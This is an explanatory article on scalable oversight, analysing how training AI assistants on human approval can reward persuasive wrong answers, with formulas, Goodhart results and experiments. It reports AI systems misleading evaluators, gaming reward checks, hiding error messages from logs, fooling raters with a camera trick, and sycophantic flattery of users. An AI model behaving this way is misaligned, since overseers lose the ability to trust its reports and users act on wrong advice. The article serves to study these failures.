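# Compelling versus correct AI advice: scalable oversight when the judge cannot check the answer

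## The problem: advice that the person asking cannot check

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems on work the supervisor cannot reliably judge. It is needed because developers train AI assistants partly on approval. People rate an assistant's answers, and training makes the highly rated kind more common. This works well when raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, but when they cannot, a convincing wrong answer gets as high a rating as a right one.

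Suppose the manager of a water utility whose older streets still have lead pipes is choosing between two plans for treating the water. Plan A adds phosphate, which forms a coating on the inside of the pipes. Plan B makes the water less acidic, so that it dissolves less metal. The manager asks an AI system which plan will keep lead below the legal limit for the next ten years. A minute later, the system recommends Plan A and gives four pages of reasons. The manager must choose this year and can't test either plan first. The manager is an operator, meaning someone who asks an AI system for advice and must act on it.

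The example is invented, but it is close to real cases. An article from AWWA, the American Water Works Association, describes AI-powered treatment plants at K-water in South Korea, in an industry that used to rely heavily on the experience and judgement of its staff. Employees at DC Water, the utility for Washington, tried out ChatGPT, and a paper in the Access Water library reports that they felt more productive and empowered in interpreting results and making decisions. The utility can't tell from those feelings whether the decisions were any better.

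### Why the operator cannot check

The manager may lack the expertise to check the answer. Someone can run a utility well without knowing enough corrosion chemistry to notice that page three misapplies a result. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, recreated this situation by giving people multiple-choice questions from practice exams, many of which require specialist knowledge. Without help, four of the five participants averaged 57 percent. Unlimited time does not always make up for a task's difficulty, either. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite an experiment in which people with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

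Lack of time is a different obstacle. Perhaps the manager could follow all four pages, given a month and a library, but the board meets on Thursday. Bowman and colleagues imitated this too, by setting a five-minute limit for questions about a short story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Four of the five participants in that group averaged 49 percent unaided and the fifth scored 89, so a good deal depends on who is checking. AI companies now have the same problem on a much larger scale. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75 percent or more of their new code, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of work threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

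The person asking may also lack the facts needed to check the advice. Even a corrosion chemist with a free month would need to know which streets have lead pipes, and thousands of American water systems do not know where theirs are, according to WPLG's *The push to remove lead pipes is on* (2026). Nobody has some of the other facts, such as what the river water will contain in eight years. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyzes mathematically what can happen when AIs are trained on ratings from people who see only part of a situation. Even when the trainers know what the raters cannot see, the ratings may fit several different goals equally well, and no learning algorithm can then be relied on to find the right goal without further assumptions. Accounting for what the raters cannot see can still improve the result.

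These obstacles should be kept separate because they call for different remedies. Casper and colleagues similarly class mistakes from haste or a partial view as tractable, and the inability to evaluate hard tasks as fundamental, meaning that overcoming it would take a different training method. That seems right for a rater who could be given another hour or more information, but it is less reassuring for the utility, because another hour would not reveal a buried pipe.

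Many questions don't have this problem. If the manager asks for a short program that averages last year's lead readings, someone can run it and compare the result with a figure worked out by hand. If the manager asks how far the reservoir will fall by tomorrow, waiting a day settles it. Neither check requires knowledge of programming or hydrology, and either would expose a wrong answer, however eloquent the explanation. Waiting would also settle the question about lead, but it would take ten years. That is too long for the manager, who must decide now, and for anyone training the assistant, who needs to judge the answer now.

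Researchers usually describe this problem with terms from Leike, who wrote about "crisp and fuzzy tasks" in the newsletter *Musings on the Alignment Problem* in November 2024. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) define a crisp task as one with clear criteria of success, where experts reliably agree on what is correct. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but people can still judge some of them well. They easily recognise a picture of a bus, for example, though hardly anyone could write down what makes it one. The problem lies with what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is also systematically flawed, meaning that mistakes lean in a particular direction rather than being random.

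The lead question doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Its criterion, the legal limit, is crisp, but nobody can apply it until the ten years are up. Until then, a person can only assess the quality of a forecast and of the argument behind it, which is a fuzzy judgment. If people tend to trust forecasts that are long, fluent and full of figures, the question is also hard to supervise.

People have long coped with bad judgement on such questions, mostly by discovering their errors later. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Physicists widely accepted the idea on little evidence, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Later results correct earlier errors in this way wherever hypotheses are easy to test. The utility will also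 learn of any error from lead readings, but only after people have drunk the water.

### How training on approval works

The manager's assistant acquired its habits long before the manager typed a question. Its developer trained it in a loop, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer takes a large number of questions and has the assistant produce two or more answers to each.
2. A judge compares the answers and marks the better one. The judge is the person or model whose verdict on an answer serves as evidence or as a training reward.
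3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the verdicts that people give. The reward model then stands in for people during training, since no workforce could rate every answer the assistant produces along the way.
4. The developer adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher with the reward model, often with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. The loop then starts again with fresh answers.

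Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Casper and colleagues reported that by 2023 it was the main way developers prepared large language models for release.

Step 3 contains most of the mathematics. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and a standard formula converts a pair of scores into a predicted verdict:

P(judge prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

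The difference between two answers' scores predicts which one a judge will prefer, much as the difference between two chess ratings predicts who will win a game. Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of winning the comparison, a lead of one point gives a 73 percent chance, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded verdicts as closely as possible, so whether an answer is correct affects its score only through the judges' verdicts. Suppose that Plan B is the right choice, but judges prefer the answer recommending Plan A in 73 comparisons out of 100. A reward model that fits those judges perfectly will give the wrong answer a lead of one point, and step 4 will push the assistant towards it.

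*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which popularised this loop, allowed for human error by assuming a 10 percent chance that the rater answers any given comparison at random. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but the reward model learns a mistake that most raters share as if it were a preference.

The judge can also be an AI model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model rates the answers, and its verdict can serve directly as the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had their judge model vote eight times on each answer and used the share of favourable votes. They think RLAIF could become the dominant method for tasks where nobody has a list of correct answers, and they consider it natural for a developer to use the previous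 generation of model to judge the next. A model judge reads quickly and cheaply, which largely solves the lack of time. But it may well know less than the model it is judging, and like a human judge it lacks details of the asker's situation, such as where the pipes are.

Researchers measure how often a judge goes wrong by comparing the judge's verdicts with the ground truth, the correct answer that the experimenters know but the judge does not. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems with reference answers, kept those answers out of the approval training, and used them only to count errors. The real tasks that worry researchers have no such answers. If they did, a developer would train on the answers directly instead of using a judge. Experiments that score judges this way therefore have to use questions that somebody can already answer, and how far their results apply to the manager's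 question is always partly a guess.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes a gap between what is correct and what looks correct to people, which opens as assistants take on more complex work. Some heavy users believe they can see this gap. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), the author writes that AI systems seem to be improving faster at making their output look good than at making it good, especially where checking is hard. This is one person's experience, mostly with two Anthropic models on unusually difficult tasks. The author suspects that poor grading during training is the main cause but has not tested this.

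### From saving labels to supervising abler systems

The phrase "scalable oversight" comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), where it had a more modest meaning. The paper's running example is a robot that cleans an office. The robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but put aside a stray phone. It could learn the difference by asking people whether they had lost anything, but it cannot ask every time. Ideally, its designers would judge its work by how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody has that long for each training example, so the designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, which the robot can pass by sweeping the mess under a rug. The paper proposes showing the robot its true reward on a small fraction of occasions and letting it learn which quick checks predict that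 reward, and when.

A year later Christiano and colleagues, working at OpenAI and DeepMind, made great progress on that form of the problem. Their raters watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the one in which better things happened. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour. Across their tasks, people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated that the human labour cost about $36 and the computing about $25, so reducing the number of labels further would have saved little.

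The same project produced an early example of the other problem. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post announcing the work, describes a robot that was meant to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The raters approved because they could not tell the difference in a flat image. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the raters judge depth.

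The same research produced a different kind of failure in the video game Pong. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of what the raters wanted, and collecting new comparisons throughout training guarded against this. With the robot hand, the raters were wrong, so more comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the mistake. The raters in the paper's experiments had a "can't tell" button, but that helps only judges who realise they have a reason to be unsure. The researchers could fix the problem easily because they were able to find out what the hand was really doing. If they had seen only what the raters saw, they would have counted it as a success.

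Since then, the meaning of the phrase has moved towards cases like the hand. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argued that for an AI system with general intelligence, scalable oversight becomes a matter of safety rather than data efficiency or human effort, because people may no longer be able to tell whether the system is acting in their interest. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. In their example, which is similar to the water utility, people with no medical training try to get only sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a doctor or the medical literature.

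In the older meaning of scalable oversight, a few hours of careful inspection would settle whether the work is good, and the problem is how to manage with fewer hours. In the newer meaning, the judge could inspect for as long as they liked and still be wrong. Both meanings remain in use, which can confuse readers of the literature. Casper and colleagues write about supervising models with limited resources and bandwidth. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both the cost of frequent evaluation and the difficulty of evaluation. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits the 2016 paper with the newer meaning.

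Remedies such as debate between AI systems, or breaking a question into parts that a person can check, are meant mainly to address the newer problem. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge progress on these methods in limited settings, but as of October 2026 they knew of no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

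## Why training on approval favours persuasive errors

Training on approval becomes a problem when an assistant can change how often the judge is wrong, and when doing so is an easier way to win approval than being right. A judge who sometimes approves wrong answers does not necessarily spoil the training. Exam markers also make mistakes, and most students still do best by learning the material.

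### Correctness, ratings and training scores

People loosely call several different things "the reward". *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* distinguishes three:

- R* is what the developer really wants, such as a correct answer. Establishing it usually takes expert evaluators with no time limit, which costs too much for large-scale training.
- R-human is the rating that an individual person gives, typically under time pressure.
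- R-train is the score that training actually raises, usually the reward model's output.

Human ratings are an imperfect measure of correctness because people take shortcuts. They overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or flattering to their views. The reward model that produces the training score then adds its own errors, because it is trained on a limited number of ratings and must estimate the rest.

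In the paper's programming task, human evaluators tended to check a program with two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore set R-train to reward any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, while R* required a program to pass all the tests, 34 on average. Passing the two simplest tests predicted the evaluators' approval better than being correct did. R-train had a correlation of 0.59 with their verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between one evaluator and another (0.63), while R* had a correlation of 0.49.

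When an assistant exploits a quirk of the reward model that people don't share, its output is often absurd. One summarisation model learned to score well on an automatic measure by writing barely readable summaries. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers and describes a training run with an AI judge in which 94 percent of the outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:". A utility manager who asked about lead and received that reply would notice the problem and ignore the reply.

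Fooling people is harder than fooling the reward model. Training exposes the assistant to R-train and never directly to R-human, so a trick that works on the reward model works on people only if they have the same weakness. Fooling people is also more harmful, because the person who should have rejected the answer believes it. Making the reward model imitate people more closely does not solve this problem, because it removes only the absurd failures and leaves the persuasive ones.

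### The approval calculation

Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers, whoever gives them. A plain adviser is right 60 percent of the time, and the judge accepts 30 percent of its errors. A persuasive adviser is right only 50 percent of the time, but the judge accepts 80 percent of its errors. Over 100 questions, they do as follows:

| | Plain adviser | Persuasive adviser |
|---|---|---|
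| Correct answers | 60 | 50 |
| Correct answers accepted | 54 | 45 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 12 | 40 |
| All answers accepted | 66 | 85 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 82% | 53% |

Training on approval will favour the persuasive adviser, because the judge approves 85 percent of its answers and only 66 percent of the plain adviser's. The judge's verdict also loses most of its value as evidence. The plain adviser's answers are correct 60 percent of the time overall and 82 percent of the time when the judge approves them. For the persuasive adviser, the figures are 50 and 53 percent.

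The persuasive adviser would win more approval than the plain one even if it were much less persuasive. At 50 percent accuracy, it does so whenever the judge accepts more than 42 percent of its errors.

A formula shows what happens to the incentive to be right. If the judge accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones (the false positive rate), then

approval = f + (t − f) × accuracy

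*Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses the factor t − f, known as Youden's J, to measure how much better than guessing an imperfect checker does. It is 0.6 for the plain adviser, so ten more correct answers would bring six more approvals. It is only 0.1 for the persuasive adviser, which would gain one approval from the same improvement. An adviser therefore has less to gain from accuracy as it becomes more persuasive.

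*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule, which comes from earlier work. A worse system can score higher than a better one only if the evaluation overrates it more, by a margin larger than the gap in their real performance. In the example, the judge's approval exceeds the plain adviser's accuracy by 6 points and the persuasive adviser's by 35. That 29-point difference is larger than the persuasive adviser's 10-point loss in accuracy.

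The numbers are invented, and they assume that an adviser loses some accuracy as it becomes more persuasive and that training can find such an adviser. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when it can, for an idealised version of the training loop. In that version, training multiplies the frequency of each answer by e^(β × score), where β is how strongly training favours high scores, and then rescales the frequencies so that they add up to one. A trait therefore becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(β × score) is higher for answers that have it than for answers that lack it.

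Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but their theorem holds for any trait, including being convincingly wrong. The size of the change also depends on p × (1 − p), where p is how often the assistant showed the trait before training. If the assistant hardly ever showed it, training changes it little.

### Selecting for high scores

Real training selects high-scoring answers from an enormous number of possible ones, rather than choosing between two ready-made advisers, which makes Goodhart's law relevant. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good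 measure."

How badly training on approval fails depends on the kind of error. Let an answer's score S be its quality Q plus its appeal A, where appeal is everything that pleases the judge without making the answer better. Suppose quality and appeal follow normal distributions (bell curves) and are independent, so an appealing answer is no more or less likely to be good. We can then ask what quality to expect from an answer with a score of s.

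Write Q as kS + R, a part proportional to the score plus a remainder, and choose k so that R has no correlation with S. The covariance of Q with S is just Var(Q), because A is independent of Q. That makes k equal to Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(A)). For jointly normal variables, no correlation means independence, so knowing the score reveals nothing about R, and

E[Q | S = s] = E[Q] + (s − E[S]) × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(A))

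If quality and appeal vary equally, an answer that scores ten points above average is on average five points better. If the variance of appeal is nine times that of quality, the answer is on average one point better. This effect is milder than Strathern's wording suggests. On these assumptions, the score always overstates the improvement, but expected quality never falls as the score rises, so training on approval would still improve the advice.

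Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give this formula and then show that something else must be going on. They had a large reward model play the part of the human judge and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, which let them look up the "true" score of any answer. As they optimised answers against a small model, the true score first rised and later fell. For the simplest method, which generates n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the true gain followed the curve

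gain = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b are constants and d measures how far the answers have moved from where they started (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much a distribution has changed). The gain peaks at some distance, and going twice as far loses all of it. The researchers fitted the curve using n up to 1,000, and it still held when they went up to 60,000.

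One possible reason for average quality to fall as scores rise is that appeal has a heavy tail, meaning that its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose an answer's score is the sum of its quality and its appeal, which are independent. Quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while appeal exceeds any value x above 1 with probability 1/x³. Quality then exceeds 10 only about once in 10²³ answers, but appeal does so once in a thousand. Nearly all the answers that score 10 or more therefore do so because of their appeal, and their average quality is about 0.3. Among answers that score 100 or more, it is about 0.03. If appeal followed the same normal distribution as quality, answers scoring at least 10 would have an average quality of about 5.

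Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this pattern is general. When appeal is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, selecting for ever higher scores returns expected quality to its level before selection. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model does not reliably prevent this, because an assistant can get an enormous average score by very rarely giving an extremely high-scoring answer, which hardly changes how it writes overall.

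El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for how strictly one can safely select on a measure whose errors have thick tails. If the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the real goal, they advise against keeping less than the top 49 percent. Keeping only the top 1 percent requires a correlation of about 0.99995. No human judge of difficult work comes close to that correlation, and training on approval selects much more strictly than the top 1 percent.

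The tails may not be heavy in practice, though. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for high-scoring text, but using the best they found for 1 percent of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, while moving the assistant a long way from its original behaviour.

They suspect that the decline measured by Gao and colleagues has another cause, which is that scoring error depends on the quality of the answer. A judge might score very good and very bad answers exactly right but score mediocre ones erratically, sometimes far too high and sometimes far too low. This judge would be right on average at every level of quality, yet the highest scores would all go to mediocre answers, because only those can be greatly overrated. Something similar could happen with a judge who scores checkable answers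 accurately and has to score the rest on presentation.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the effect of training depends on how strongly it optimises for the reward model's scores. An assistant has three possible answers to a question, with qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It gives each of the first two 49 percent of the time and the third only 2 percent of the time. The reward model overvalues a feature of the third answer, so it scores the three at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. If one applies the weighting formula from Shapira and colleagues and slowly raises β, average quality climbs from 0.74 to about 0.86 as the best answer displaces the middling one. Someone who checked at that point would conclude that the training had worked, but raising β much further lowers average quality towards 0.4, because the rare bad answer takes over.

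Collecting more ratings helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that in a model with normally distributed quality, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies the gain by only about 1.4. This rule closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons. But like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model in place of people. Both studies therefore measure how R-train departs from the judge's verdicts, without testing how those verdicts depart from the truth.

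### When the judge sees only part of what happened

A judge may also go wrong because part of the assistant's work is out of sight. An assistant that runs commands on a computer, for example, may leave a log, and the log may be all that the rater reads. *When Your AIs Deceive You* defines two failures that can follow, by comparing the assistant that wins the most approval with the one that would truly be best:

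- In deceptive inflation, raters overestimate the assistant's work by more on average, and its approval goes up.
- In overjustification, raters underestimate the work by less on average, but the work itself gets worse.

The paper illustrates both with an assistant that has to install software. In one case, the installation may fail, and the assistant can redirect error messages away from the log. If the log shows nothing for that step, the user can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and hid the failure. If the user thinks hiding is unlikely, a missing entry looks better than an error message, so the assistant learns in training to hide its errors.

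In the other case, a successful installation normally leaves no trace in the log, so a suspicious user assumes that the assistant never attempted it. Training then teaches the assistant to print a long log that the user doesn't want to read. The paper compares this with a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan next week's. Some of the four pages that the utility manager received may also be there to prove that the work was done.

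The paper proves that at least one of these failures must occur if the assistant that wins the most approval is not the best one and the best one wins less approval. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. An assistant can win more approval with worse work only if the judge's estimate of that work is more flattering, which requires larger overestimates or smaller underestimates.

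One remedy is to model what the raters believed. Ordinary RLHF treats a rating as a judgment of what the assistant did, whereas a belief-aware version treats it as a judgment of what the rater thought the assistant did. When raters approved of the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object, the belief-aware version would count their approval as evidence that they like grasping, not that they like a hand in front of the camera.

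*When Your AIs Deceive You* tested this in four simulated versions of the installation problem. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong behaviour in all four. The belief-aware version chose the right one in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was suppressing error messages, so the ratings can't show whether the user minds the suppression.

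The test had a large advantage because the researchers wrote the simulated user and knew its beliefs exactly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea further and proposes a simpler method for cases where the raters understand everything they see but don't see everything. The developer gives the reward model only what the raters saw. A reward model given the full record, including the hidden error messages, can learn to associate hidden errors with approval.

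Li and colleagues object that belief models need somebody to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which is impractical for open-ended conversation. Belief models also leave the original problem unsolved in the lead question. The developer can easily guess that the manager approved Plan A believing it would keep lead below the limit, but using that guess still requires a way to tell which new answers would actually do so.

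### When the argument holds and when it fails

The argument holds only if the judge's errors are systematic, meaning that something about an answer triggers them. If the judge accepts 90 percent of right answers and a random 30 percent of wrong ones, approval equals 0.3 + 0.6 × accuracy, so the adviser can raise it only by being right more often. Training can still work despite a lot of this random noise. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40 percent of a set of mathematics questions. The model still improved from 5 to 72 percent on a test, compared with 76 percent when trained with clean rewards. But another model in the same experiment collapsed when only 30 percent of the rewards were wrong.

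Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained small models to do sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using an otherwise perfect checker with deliberate faults. Moderate random faults slowed learning but barely changed the final result. Then they made the checker accept any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to include it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but their progress stalled early. When the word was "python", the models began writing imitation code with made-up results, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

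The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how training would turn out. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, yet it led to worse training. This suggests that measuring a judge's accuracy once, before training begins, is not enough to approve it.

Using several judges removes errors only if the judges err independently. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias that checking their agreement will not reveal. AI judges have this problem too. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study found that nine leading models together were worth about two independent votes.

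The model must also produce some persuasive errors during training for training to reinforce them. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, rare phrases that usually accompanied bad answers tended to disappear before the models could learn to exploit them. Chance also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite ten training runs against an AI judge, five of which collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Language models probably produce persuasive errors readily, since human writing contains many confident, fluent errors. The optimisation pressure must also be strong enough. In the three-answer example, results improved under light pressure and got worse only under heavy pressure, which is a reason to stop training early if the right point can be identified.

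None of this requires the assistant to intend to deceive anyone. The calculations depend only on how often it gives certain answers and how the judge responds to them. Deceptive inflation, despite its name, is defined by average errors and approval, so an assistant could meet the definition without knowing what its raters believe. A developer therefore cannot rule out persuasive errors by showing that an assistant has no wish to mislead.

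The argument doesn't hold where checking is easy and reliable. If the judge never accepts a wrong answer, wrong answers earn no approval, however persuasive they are. Occasional checks can also help. Egashira and colleagues found that using the perfect checker every tenth step was mostly enough to get the stalled models learning again, though the "python" case needed it every second step. The models usually kept the trigger word but learned to combine it with correct work.

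An easy check still has to test the right thing. Gupta and Joshi report that, for 28.5 percent of a sample of software repair tasks, an automated attacker found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Researchers disagree about whether checking an answer is generally easier than producing one.

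## What approval training has been measured to do

The calculations so far show when training on approval would favour persuasive errors. To test whether it does, researchers have to compare how people judge a model's answers before and after training, using questions with known answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, reports the first systematic experiment of this kind.

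### The first direct test

The experiment had two tasks. In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, from the APPS benchmark, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult puzzle. The reading model was Llama 2 and the programming model was DeepSeek-Coder, both small models with about seven billion parameters.

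The researchers trained the reading model twice, each time with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's verdicts on the same kind of answer and argument. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask questions and compare two chatbots' replies. For programming, the researchers used the two simple tests described in the previous section as the reward.

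Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could write and run their own tests. The researchers screened both groups with practice questions, paid more for correct verdicts, and did not tell the evaluators whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

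| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Mistaken verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last row compares the model's answers on questions it got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions cannot explain the increase.

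With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. Since about half the answers were right, this means they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. In the approval formula, t − f had become negative, so a more accurate adviser would have received less approval.

Wen and colleagues checked whether reduced effort or a few gullible evaluators could explain the result. Effort had not fallen, since evaluators used the full three minutes on answers to the reading questions from both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71, 76 and 90 percent of the evaluators in the three cases, so the result did not come from just a few people.

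Models trained directly on correctness instead became more accurate, and people's false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. On the reading task, the reward did not depend on the model's explanations, which were generally unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure.

### How wrong answers became convincing

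The reading model made up evidence both before and after training, but did so more convincingly after. When asked about open-access journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and then for the other, which made its errors easier to notice. Training made its arguments more consistent and its fallacies harder to spot.

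The programming model learned to pass the checks that people make. Its faulty programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's faulty programs typically failed the first. In one pair of wrong solutions, the trained model's program passed 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3 percent, but only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their tests.

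The researchers tried to detect flawed programs automatically with a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity instead of its answers. The probe did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write bad code when a trigger was present. The failure fits the point that persuasive errors need no intent to deceive, since a model without that intent may have no sign of it to detect, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

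### Objections and a disputed experiment

The models were small even for 2024, which could bias the result in either direction. A more capable model can write better deceptive arguments, but it can also answer more questions correctly, which leaves fewer wrong answers to defend.

Evaluators in the reading task had three minutes, which is not enough to read a passage of several thousand words, so the task tested the effect of short time more than lack of expertise. They might have caught many of these errors with another hour.

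In the programming experiment, the researchers rewarded programs for passing two simple tests. The faulty programs also passed tests that the evaluators wrote themselves and the model had never seen, so the result goes beyond the tests used in the reward. The experiment shows that a reward that imitates people's checking habits can produce faulty work that people fail to catch.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised a more serious problem after reading the experiment's code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training program cut each story to its first few hundred tokens (word fragments), less than a tenth of the average length. They had another AI model check whether the questions could be answered from the remaining text, and it judged about 86 to 88 percent of them unanswerable. The reward model was never given the story.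 Training under these conditions can hardly teach a model to answer correctly, though it can teach it to argue well for a guess. In the critics' reruns, the trained models chose the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. In the original set-up, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose along with the reward, from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

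The programming task had a milder version of the fault. The training program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. The critics answer that the paper never mentioned the cuts and presented its set-up as ordinary RLHF. The critics seem right on that point, since a developer who found that most training questions were unanswerable would fix them.

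However, the critics did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they retrained the model in only one of the three cases. The false positive rates in the table still measure how people responded to those models. The two sets of results are compatible. Approval training taught the model to find the right answer where it could, and made its guesses more convincing where it could not. The lead question is partly one where the model can only guess, since nobody has all the facts yet.

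*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also compares a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80 percent of the model's responses received the top rating, a 48 percent increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also produced much more of four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). These results show that higher satisfaction can come with less trustworthy language, but they do not measure the share of wrong answers that people accepted.

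### Agreement with the user

An assistant can also win a person's approval by agreeing with them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic. Wen and colleagues point out that the main experiments used natural prompts, but that in the tests on people, the researchers told the model to deceive the participants. The work therefore left open whether training alone would teach a model to mislead people.

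In the best-known case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it used signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train its models. It wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback in the GPT-4o update, and that the model had drifted towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI promised to change its training techniques and the standing instructions it gives the model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy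 in GPT‑4o*.

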